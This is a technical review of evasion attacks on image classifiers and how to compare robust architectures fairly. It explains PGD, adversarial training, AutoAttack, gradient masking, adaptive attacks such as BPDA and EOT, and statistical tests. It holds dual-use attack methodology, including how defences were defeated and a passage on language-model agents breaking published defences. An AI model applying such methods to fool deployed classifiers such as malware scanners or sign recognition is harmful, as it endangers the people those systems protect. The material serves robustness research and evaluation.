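# Choosing model architectures that resist evasion attacks, and what they cost in accuracy and computing

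## What evasion attacks are and which design choices are at issue

An evasion attack is a change to an input, made while a trained model is in use, that causes the model to give a wrong output. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), moving each pixel value in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007 changed the label given by GoogLeNet, an image classifier, from "panda" to "gibbon". On GoogLeNet's input scale, 0.007 is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and people can't see a difference between the two pictures. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the result.

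Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had introduced the term a year earlier in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they produced an adversarial example for every sample they tried, in every network they studied. This weakness matters wherever someone gains from a wrong answer, for instance by getting malware past a scanner or hiding a stop sign from a car. Anyone choosing a model for such a setting needs to know whether some designs are harder to fool than others, by how much, and how much accuracy they lose and extra computing they need.

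### The attack, and two things it is easily confused with

Write f for the classifier, x for an input and y for its correct label. The attacker has a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed, and looks for an x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a change. The altered input must also be valid, so an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 must keep them in that range. These conditions describe an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a specific wrong label t, so the second condition becomes f(x′) = t.

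The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes evasion from data poisoning by when the attack happens. A poisoning attacker tampers with the training data before or during training, while an evasion attacker changes only the inputs to a finished model. In a backdoor attack, the attacker acts at both stages, planting a pattern during training and later adding the same pattern to inputs.

Random noise is much weaker than an evasion attack. Szegedy and colleagues tested both on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes of about 0.06, measured the same way, reduced accuracy to zero.

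Simple arithmetic explains why a deliberate change has more effect than random noise of the same size. In a single linear unit with n weights, each of magnitude m, an attacker can move every input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that these small changes add up, and here they move the unit's output by εmn. If the signs are random, the shifts mostly cancel and the output typically moves by only εm√n. For a 32×32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, the deliberate change therefore has roughly 55 times the effect of the random one. Real networks are not linear, but they seem to be close enough for the argument to apply. Training on random noise gives little protection for the same reason. In their MNIST experiments, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training with random noise of the same size reduced that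 only to 86.2%, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

### What the attacker knows, may change and wants

A robustness score means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and may change. The attacker's knowledge affects the score most. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can therefore compute gradients, which show how each input value affects the model's error. A query-based attacker can only submit inputs and read the answers. A transfer attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and hopes they also fool the target model. According to OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide from an open software-security community, an attacker who knows nothing about the model typically needs thousands of queries, one with full knowledge needs about a tenth as many, and a transfer attacker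 needs none on the target.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) measured one defended network's accuracy under several of these conditions. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, and the network classified 87.3% of the unaltered images correctly. A seven-step white-box attack reduced that to 50.0%. When they ran the same attack on an independently trained copy and tested the original network on the resulting images, its accuracy was 64.2%. When the copy had no defensive training, accuracy was 86.0%, so reporting only that result would have made the network look nearly immune.

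Transfer attacks can be even less effective outside the laboratory. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) put printed stickers on road signs and drove four commercial car models past them. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute model and car. Their overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that had proposed them. However, they succeeded every time against some of the cars' functions. The researchers suspect that part of the protection came from outside the classifier, because these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so a sticker meant to hide the sign has to work at every moment of detection.

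Most comparisons of model designs assume a white-box attacker. According to NIST, this is because white-box tests show how a system holds up against the worst case, even though the assumption is a strong one. Keeping a model secret is also an unreliable defense, since an attacker who steals or copies the model can evade it much more easily.

The limit on what an attacker may change is mostly a convention. A norm budget, which caps the size of the change, is easy to state and compute with, and a small one keeps an image looking the same to a person. Norm budgets do not describe stickers, rotations or rewritten malware well.

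### Comparing budgets in different norms

Two norms dominate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one input value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10 the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, meaning that every value may move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Budgets in the two norms look alike on paper and differ a great deal in what they allow. For a change v to an input with n values,

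‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖2 ≤ √n · ‖v‖∞.

With n = 3,072, √n is about 55.4, so an attacker who moves every value by the full 8/255 makes an ℓ2 change of 55.4 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Work on guaranteed robustness commonly uses an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. An attacker who spreads that budget evenly over the image can move each value by only 36/255 ÷ 55.4, or about 0.65/255, which is less than one brightness step.

So a guarantee at ℓ2 = 36/255 covers every ℓ∞ change up to 0.65/255, but not every change up to 8/255. Covering all of those would take an ℓ2 budget about twelve times larger. The 8/255 test doesn't contain the ℓ2 test either, because an ℓ2 attacker may change a single value by 36/255. The factor between the two norms also grows with image size, reaching about 388 at 224×224 pixels, a common input size for larger photographs.

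### How an attack finds the change

The panda came from the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. The attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss (the number that training tries to make small) with respect to the input, keeps only the sign for each value, and moves every value by ε in the direction that makes the loss larger. Projected gradient descent, PGD for short, does the same thing in smaller steps with a correction after each:

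1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current input.
3. Move every value by a step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back into the budget. For ℓ∞ this means clipping any value that has strayed more than ε from its original, and then any that has left the legal range.
5. Repeat from the second step, K times in all.

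In symbols, one round is x′ₖ₊₁ = Π(x′ₖ + α · sign ∇L(θ, x′ₖ, y)), where θ stands for the model's parameters and Π for the projection. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, both measured in brightness levels. Seven such steps could move a value by 14, so the projection is needed to keep the change within 8.

More steps make an attack stronger, up to a point. Their network's accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. In later testing, some models, including one described below, were less accurate under attack than their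 PGD scores had suggested.

### Adversarial training and TRADES

The most widely used defence puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

To approximate the inner maximum, which is the attacker's problem, the trainer runs PGD on each image in a batch against the current network. The trainer then works toward the outer minimum by updating the parameters on the altered images, and goes on to the next batch. An inner attack that uses less computation can make this training fail. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step method at large budgets, the network overfitted to that method's narrow set of examples and had no resistance to PGD. PGD needs much more computation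 because each of its K attack steps requires its own pass through the network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large comparison of ways to adapt pretrained image models, estimates that training with K = 10 takes about ten times as much computation as normal training.

The main variant is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They start from an identity. An input counts towards the robust error if the model gets it wrong to begin with, or if the model gets it right but a decision boundary lies within ε of it. Hence robust error = natural error + boundary error, and the loss has one term for each:

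L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ).

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs. The second penalises any difference between the model's output on x and its output on x's worst neighbour, without using the correct label. It measures this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how far apart two probability distributions are. At x′ = x, the divergence and its gradient are both zero, which would leave PGD stuck, so the algorithm first adds a little random noise to x′.

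The weight β controls the trade-off between the two kinds of error. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 5 for a small residual network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 44.7% to 50.6%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.0% to 81.7%. *SORA* (2026), which concerns faster adversarial training, still uses their preferred setting of 6 for its TRADES baseline. The choice of β complicates comparisons between architectures, because two papers can train the same network at different settings and get different scores.

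### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs. Robust accuracy is accuracy on test inputs under a stated attack and budget. A buyer would like to know the accuracy against the worst possible attack within the budget. Robust accuracy is only an upper bound on that figure, because the adversarial examples an attack finds are real, but it may miss others.

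The best TRADES model shows how much accuracy under a given attack can overstate robustness. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, just under 8/255, Zhang and colleagues measured 81.24% accuracy under the C&W attack, 61.38% under DeepFool and 56.61% under twenty-step PGD. Running PGD for a thousand steps lowered accuracy only to 56.43%, but RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, lists the same model at 53.08% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks used as the standard test. Even AutoAttack can overstate robustness. The accuracy of one entry, a residual network with an extra block based on differential equations, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added adversarial examples generated on the model its developers had built it from.

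Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a guarantee that no change within the budget alters the answer. The true worst-case accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the robust accuracy, if both are measured at the same budget and on the same inputs. For one small five-layer network on RobustBench, these are 32.24% and 32.64%, so its worst-case accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But its clean accuracy is 44.73%, which few people would accept on a ten-class problem.

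### The decisions open to a designer

Someone building a classifier under this threat controls roughly the following:

- the model family: convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image; transformers, which relate all parts of the image to one another through attention; or hybrids of the two
- the size of the network, and how it divides that size between depth and width
- the internal parts, such as activation functions, normalisation, the order of layers within a block, and the stem (the first layers, which turn pixels into features)
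- a limit on the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in the output to change in the input
- randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input
- preprocessing, from simple image transformations to purification, in which a generative model tries to remove the adversarial change before classification

Training is also a design choice. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* treats the pretrained starting point, the loss and the fine-tuning method as choices on a par with architecture type and size, and tests 240 combinations of them. The effect of training can outweigh that of everything in the list above. In the April 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, an undefended WideResNet-28-10 (a convolutional residual network with 28 layers, ten times as wide as the basic version) has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at 8/255. The same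 architecture appears about twenty times in that table and reaches 67.73% robust accuracy with the best training. The highest robust accuracy for any architecture is 73.71%, about six points more, but that model also trained on 300 million synthetic images, compared with 20 million for the WideResNet-28-10.

Undefended models score about zero at this budget, which leaves little to compare. Researchers therefore mostly compare architectures using models that have had adversarial training, and a difference of a few points is meaningful only if the models were trained the same way.

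## Testing candidate models so that their scores can be compared

A comparison can be unfair even when the models are trained the same way. If an attack works on one vulnerable design but fails on another, the second will look robust when it isn't. This has often happened, including to networks near the top of public rankings. Anyone comparing architectures therefore needs to know how the standard test works and how some designs have passed it without being robust. Even with a sound test, two scores can differ by chance.

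### The four attacks in AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack because researchers kept testing their own defences with badly tuned attacks. AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, so the tester has nothing to tune.

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of PGD. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and its success depends heavily on the size chosen. Croce and Hein's replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points during its 100 iterations. It halves the step and returns to the best point found so far if the loss rose in fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

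The two versions maximise different losses. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. As p approaches 1, the gradient shrinks towards zero, and on a very confident model the computer rounds it to exactly zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. A designer can cause this by accident, since multiplying all of a network's output scores by 1,000 makes it look far more confident without changing its decisions. One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests had a clean accuracy of 81.30% and kept 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack, but only 40.22% under all four attacks together.

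The other version avoids the problem with a loss called the difference of logits ratio. Write z_y for the raw score (the logit) of the correct class, and z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ for the highest, second-highest and third-highest scores of any class. Then

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

The numerator of the loss is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Multiplying every score by the same positive number scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss doesn't change. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss to target each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

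The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes, checks the model's scores and keeps the changes that move the scores toward a wrong label, for up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Using different attacks matters because each one does worse than another on some models. Croce and Hein compared every attack with the best single attack on each model. The largest shortfall was under 12 points for the DLR attack, but 59 for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for the cross-entropy attack.

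Croce and Hein then retested 49 published models that involve no randomness. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the remaining model, its result was within 0.03 points of the one reported from a test that used 180 restarts and much more computation. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences, and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

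### Which models RobustBench admits

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to every entry at a fixed budget. For CIFAR-10 this is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, and for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, it is 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, explain that they admit only models that a standard test can handle, and they set three conditions:

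- The model must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input. Rounding the input to a few levels, for example, makes the gradient zero, so PGD cannot move. Testers must then fall back on query-based attacks, which are usually weaker, or write an attack for that particular model.
- The same input must always produce the same output. With a randomised model the answer can change from run to run, so "robust accuracy" no longer means the same thing as for other models. The randomness also makes gradient estimates noisy, which weakens standard attacks.
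- The model must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or very expensive, and testers usually need a combination of hand-made losses to attack it.

Croce and colleagues exclude such designs because they tend to make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard. For instance, randomised smoothing breaks the second rule even though it can give real guarantees. A design's absence from RobustBench is therefore no evidence against it, and the top entry is only the best among models that follow the rules.

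The gradient rule is also incomplete. It requires non-zero gradients, but a non-zero gradient can still point in a direction that doesn't help the attack.

### Gradient masking and its symptoms

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. A simple case, adapted from an example in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), is an otherwise undefended network that rounds its final scores to a very fine grid. The rounding hardly changes the network's decisions, but it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so PGD stalls and a careless tester would report near-perfect robustness. An attacker can still work out which way to change the input by comparing the scores at two nearby inputs.

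*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identifies three ways that defences obscure gradients. Some defences contain steps that have no usable derivative or introduce numerical errors that corrupt the gradient. Others behave randomly, so a gradient computed from one run misrepresents the next. Still others feed the output of one computation into another many times, which makes the gradient explode or vanish.

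Athalye and colleagues also listed results that should make a tester suspicious:

- A query-based attack beats a white-box attack. The white-box attacker has all the same information and more, so this should not happen if the gradients are any good.
- A one-step attack beats an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative attack has got stuck.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed.
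- A much larger budget doesn't raise the attack's success rate.
- An unlimited budget doesn't bring accuracy to zero.

The last two are easy to check and hard to explain away. Tramèr and colleagues examined one defence whose developers could not bring its accuracy to zero on MNIST even at ε = 0.5. Pixels there run from 0 to 1, so a change of that size can turn every digit into the same grey square, which means the developers' attack was at fault. Passing all five checks is weaker evidence than failing one, because Athalye and colleagues warn that these symptoms may not reveal every case.

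### Adaptive attacks

Testers counter gradient masking with an adaptive attack, which they design using knowledge of the particular defence under test.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker estimate gradients through a step that has no useful derivative. Suppose one layer h of a network is a staircase function. The attacker picks a smooth function g that behaves roughly like h. The attacker computes the model's output with the real network, but uses the derivative of g in place of the derivative of h when computing the gradient backwards from the output to the input. If h returns something close to its own input, as a denoising filter does, g can be the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The resulting gradient points in a useful direction but is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more iterations. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack became much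 weaker or failed completely when they also used g in place of h to compute the output.

Expectation over transformation, or EOT, deals with randomness. If the model applies a random transformation t before classifying, the attacker aims at its average behaviour, using the identity

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ f(tᵢ(x)).

An attack on a randomised model can average the gradients from n runs on the same input, with fresh randomness each time. Croce and Hein used n = 20 when they adapted AutoAttack to randomised defences. They measured lower accuracies for nine such models than the developers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for seven of them.

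Athalye and colleagues used these techniques, and a change of variables for defences that contain optimisation loops, to evaluate nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no formal guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training.

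Developers responded by running adaptive attacks of their own, and by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless defeated all thirteen defences they examined from the main conferences, without needing new techniques. The developers had often reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without checking whether it suited theirs. One team had built a detector that adds noise to an input and looks for unusual shifts in the model's scores. They tested it with EOT and reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. But in their attack they had tried to maximise the model's confidence in the wrong answer, and unusual confidence was part of what the detector picked up. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered images to match the scores of an ordinary image from another class. Combined with EOT, this fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

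"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences it tested. It adds that some version of the ideas behind these defences might still help, but a strong adaptive test would have to demonstrate it.

### Three architectural defences after retesting

Many of the defences in those studies cleaned the input or detected attacks. The same thing happens with changes inside the network. This is easy to see on RobustBench, which lists both the AutoAttack score and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved.

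**k-winners-take-all** replaces the usual activation function with one that keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which outputs the layer keeps, so the network's final output can change abruptly. Its developers intended this to make gradients useless to an attacker. For a ResNet-18, a small residual network, they reported 50.0% robust accuracy with adversarial training and 13.1% without. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that the developers tested against a weak transfer attack but not against an attacker who could query the model.

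Tramèr and colleagues found that the loss along a line through an image had flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, so the gradient at any point described only the stretch it was on. They therefore averaged the slope over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the input at each step, which applies the EOT idea to a deterministic network. Accuracy fell to 0.16% for the adversarially trained network and to 0% for the other. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 with an ordinary activation function keeps close to 48% under a strong version of PGD, so k-winners-take-all had removed nearly all the benefit of the training. This is probably because the attack used during training was failing too, so the network was never trained on good adversarial examples.

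RobustBench lists a different k-winners-take-all network, a DenseNet-121, with a reported accuracy of 52.4% under attack. Croce and Hein's results for each attack show gradient masking in this network. FAB left accuracy at its clean level of 79.28%, the cross-entropy attack reduced it to 39.99%, and the DLR attack reduced it to 32.34%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. All four together reduced it to 18.50%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced it to 7.40%. Because of this case, Croce and colleagues added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished.

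**The neural-ODE block** has a more principled argument behind it. A residual network updates its features in steps, z(t+1) = z(t) + f(z(t)). A neural ODE replaces these steps with the differential equation dz/dt = f(z), which the features follow for a fixed time T. In *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021) placed such a block between a network's feature extractor and its final layer. They trained it so that the features of real images lie near stable equilibrium points. At an equilibrium f(z) = 0, and it is stable if every eigenvalue of the matrix of derivatives of f has a negative real part. Features pushed slightly away from a stable point drift back, so a small disturbance should die out before it reaches the final layer. Because computing the eigenvalues of a large matrix takes a lot of computation,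 Kang and colleagues constrained its entries instead. They required each diagonal entry to be negative and larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, which ensures that every eigenvalue has a negative real part.

The argument covers features that start close enough to an equilibrium, but it doesn't limit how far an attacker can move the features by changing the pixels. The training constraints also hold only on average over the data. As mentioned earlier, this network's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% under a transfer attack from the model it was built on. That model has a best known accuracy of 66.56%, so the apparent gain of almost five points became a loss of more than two. Transfer attacks are normally weak, but this one found many examples that AutoAttack's direct attacks missed.

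**MeanSparse** is the most recent of the three and the closest call. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, take a network that has already had adversarial training, freeze its weights and insert an operator before each activation function. For each channel (one feature map in a layer) they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training set. The operator then maps a feature value a as follows:

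a ↦ μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and a ↦ a otherwise.

The rationale for the operator is that small variations around the mean are of little use to the classifier, but an attacker can exploit them. Adding the operator takes one pass through the training data, less than two minutes for a large CIFAR-10 network, and barely lowers clean accuracy. It raised the AutoAttack score of the best CIFAR-10 model, a WideResNet-94-16, from 73.71% to 75.28%.

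Inside the band around the mean, the operator's output is constant and its gradient is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledged this gradient masking and tested for it. On a ResNet-18, the operator with α = 0.2 still raised accuracy under Square Attack from 57.37% to 60.30%. They also wrote an adaptive attack with a penalty for changing features that the operator would block. Under that attack, the ResNet-18's accuracy was 53.56% with α = 0.2 and 55.26% with α = 0.35, compared with 51.56% without the operator. But the main part of the attack still had to compute gradients through the flat bands. RobustBench's figures come from Auto-PGD with BPDA, which replaces the zero gradient with a usable one, and in those tests the operator's advantage disappeared.

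| Component | Network | AutoAttack | Best known | Same network without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | DenseNet-121 | 18.50% | 7.40% | not listed |
| Neural-ODE block | WideResNet-70-16 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| MeanSparse | WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |

The ResNet-18 and leaderboard results are for different networks, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Still, someone choosing a large model has no good evidence that MeanSparse would help.

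Each of these failures was found with a check that takes fairly little computing: more random starts for Square Attack, a transfer attack from the unmodified network, and a substitute gradient for one flat operation. A designer who adds a new component can run all three before accepting a gain in robustness as real.

### How far to trust a standard score

AutoAttack seems to be accurate for ordinary networks. In the April 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, 16 of 99 entries have a best known accuracy below their AutoAttack score. Eleven of these are plain residual networks with adversarial training, whose developers also ran their own attack, and their gaps are between 0.01 and 0.13 points. The other five, with gaps of 0.37 to 11.10 points, are the four models in the table above and a system that mixes the outputs of two networks. The remaining 83 entries are weaker evidence of AutoAttack's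 accuracy than they seem, because nobody may have tried a stronger attack on many of them.

Researchers have tried to improve on a fixed set of attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a way to assemble an ensemble of attacks automatically from building blocks that include AutoAttack's components. *AUTO-ART* (2026), a preprint by Talluri, an independent researcher, combines a literature review with a testing tool. According to Talluri, Guo and colleagues developed an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models by handling cases in which the gradient of one part of the loss outweighs the rest. Li and colleagues (2025) found that TRADES can mask gradients at some combinations of batch size, learning rate and β. If that result holds up, a training setting could inflate an ordinary network's score and distort comparisons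 between architectures.

Talluri also summarises work by Carlini and colleagues (2025), who asked AI agents built on language models to break published defences. The best agent broke 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of defences in their original research code. A stronger language model broke 54% and 21% respectively. These results suggest that Tramèr and colleagues' claim about automation was too strong, though only slightly at the time. Agents have improved since 2025, so a tester could probably automate more now.

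His own tool screens models before the compute-heavy attacks begin. He reports that 92% of its warnings of gradient masking were correct, and that a fast screening score ranks models much as AutoAttack does, with a rank correlation of at least 0.81. Nobody else appears to have checked these numbers. Agreement with AutoAttack is also weak evidence that the score is reliable for the unusual designs on which AutoAttack itself gives wrong results.

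### Training the candidates on equal terms

Once the attack is sound, differences between two models' scores should come only from their architectures, so every candidate needs the same training data, loss, attack, computing budget and tuning effort.

Training data has the largest effect. RobustBench lists two WideResNet-70-16 models from the same study. The one trained on CIFAR-10 alone has a robust accuracy of 57.14%, and the one trained with extra data has 65.87%. A third model with the same architecture, trained with 50 million synthetic images, reaches 70.69%. That is a range of more than 13 points, and no change of architecture discussed so far has an effect close to that size. The loss function matters less, but enough to confuse a close comparison. Two WideResNet-28-10 entries, each trained with 20 million synthetic images, score 67.31% and 67.73%, and the better one comes from a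 study that proposed a new loss.

"The same attack" has to mean an equally strong attack, which sometimes requires different code for different candidates. If a candidate contains a flat or random operation, it needs BPDA or EOT in both training and testing. Otherwise its training examples will be too weak, as they apparently were for k-winners-take-all. The budgets should also match exactly, since several RobustBench entries use 0.031 instead of 8/255.

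Candidate models can reasonably be trained for either the same number of passes through the data or the same computing time. Equal passes give a larger or slower network more computation, which suits a designer who wants the best model however much computing it takes. Equal computing time suits a designer with a fixed budget, but a larger or slower network then gets fewer passes, and its training may stop before it has finished learning.

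Equal tuning effort is the easiest condition to break without noticing. A developer may try thirty settings for a new architecture and run the old one once with settings from an earlier paper. In a fair test, the developer tries the same number of settings for every candidate, over comparable ranges, and chooses among those settings using validation images that play no part in the final score. The developer also uses validation images to decide when to stop training. In their ResNet-18 experiments, Amini and colleagues kept the version of the network with the highest PGD accuracy on the test set. This probably inflates all their scores a little, even if it affects the original and modified networks alike.

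### Sampling error, paired tests and training seeds

Two RobustBench entries come close to meeting these conditions. Both models trained on 50 million synthetic images. The ordinary WideResNet-70-16 has 70.69% robust accuracy, while RaWideResNet-70-16, which adds modules that rescale each layer's channels, among other changes, has 71.07%. It is unclear whether this 0.38-point gain is real.

Each test image gives a yes-or-no result, so an accuracy p measured on n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 71.07% on 10,000 images that is 0.45 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.9. If the two models had been tested on separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference would be

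√[(0.7107 × 0.2893 + 0.7069 × 0.2931) / 10,000] ≈ 0.0064.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±1.3 points, more than three times the observed gain. Narrowing the interval to ±0.38 would take roughly 110,000 test images, but CIFAR-10 has only 10,000. Croce and Hein used 1,000 images for their ImageNet models, which gives an interval of about ±4.4 points for the difference between two accuracies near 50%.

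These intervals account only for chance in which images are in the test set. MeanSparse's gain of 1.57 points on the WideResNet-94-16 lay outside its interval of ±1.2, so it was statistically significant by this standard, but a better attack still removed it. The later deficit of 0.61 points is well within the interval, so RobustBench's figures show that the gain is gone, but not that the operator harmed that network.

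A paired test can detect smaller differences from the same images. Two similar networks tend to fail on the same hard images, and those images say nothing about which network is better. The informative images are the ones on which the networks disagree. Let b be the number that only the first model classifies correctly under attack, and c the number that only the second does. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately √(b + c)/n. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired yes-or-no results, computes

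(b − c) / √(b + c)

and treats a value beyond ±1.96 as significant at the 5% level. Here b − c = 38. If the two networks disagree on 1,000 images, split 519 to 481, the result is 1.2 and the interval is ±0.6 points, half the unpaired width but still too wide. The gain becomes significant only if they disagree on fewer than about 375 images. RobustBench's table lists totals, from which nobody can work out b and c. A tester has to run both models on the same images and record which ones survive all the attacks. Croce and colleagues' collection of downloadable models makes this practical for many of the entries.

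A significant result from a paired test applies only to the two sets of trained weights it compared. Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so repeating it with the same settings gives a somewhat different score. To compare architectures, a tester has to train each one several times with different random seeds and compare the average scores. Suppose, for illustration, that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Three runs of each architecture give a 95% interval of about ±0.7 points for the difference between the averages, and it takes seven runs of each to get below ±0.38. These intervals leave out the sampling error from the choice of test images, because all the runs share one test set.

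Few groups have the computing power to train a 70-layer network fourteen times on 50 million images. Smaller networks are more practical. Amini and colleagues needed about six hours on one A100 graphics processor to train a ResNet-18 adversarially and twenty minutes to test it, so seven runs of two designs would take under 90 hours. However, a change that helps a ResNet-18 may not help a network many times its size.

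## Choosing between convolutional, transformer and hybrid networks

Designing an image classifier usually starts with choosing between a convolutional network, a transformer and a hybrid of the two. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2021 about whether transformers are harder to attack. The three differ mainly in how one part of an image can influence the features computed for another part.

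A convolutional layer slides a small filter, often 3×3 pixels, over the image. At each position it multiplies the values under the filter by a set of weights and adds the results. The weights are the same at every position and for every image. Because the filter is small, one layer mixes only neighbouring pixels, and information from opposite corners is combined only after many layers.

A vision transformer, or ViT, first cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. From each token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares every query with every key and replaces each token with a weighted average of all the values:

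Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V.

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns each row of comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1. Any patch can influence any other in a single layer, and the weights depend on the image. Hybrids use convolutions in some layers, often the early ones, and attention in others.

Either transformers or convolutional networks could plausibly be harder to attack. A transformer averages over the whole image, which might dilute a local change, and if it relies on overall shape, an attacker gains less by altering fine texture. But its attention weights depend on the input, so an attacker who alters the pixels can also redirect the attention. Convolutions don't allow this because their weights are fixed. Their locality helps less than it might seem, though, because the usual norm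 budgets let the attacker change every pixel at once.

### Early claims and the first matched comparison

The early evidence in favor of transformers came from models that had no adversarial training. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) cites three studies from 2021 and 2022 which found that ViTs often lose less accuracy than residual networks on noisy, blurred or otherwise corrupted images. Results for deliberate attacks were less clear. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) describes two studies that compared ordinarily trained ViTs and residual networks and concluded that which is more robust depends on the threat model.

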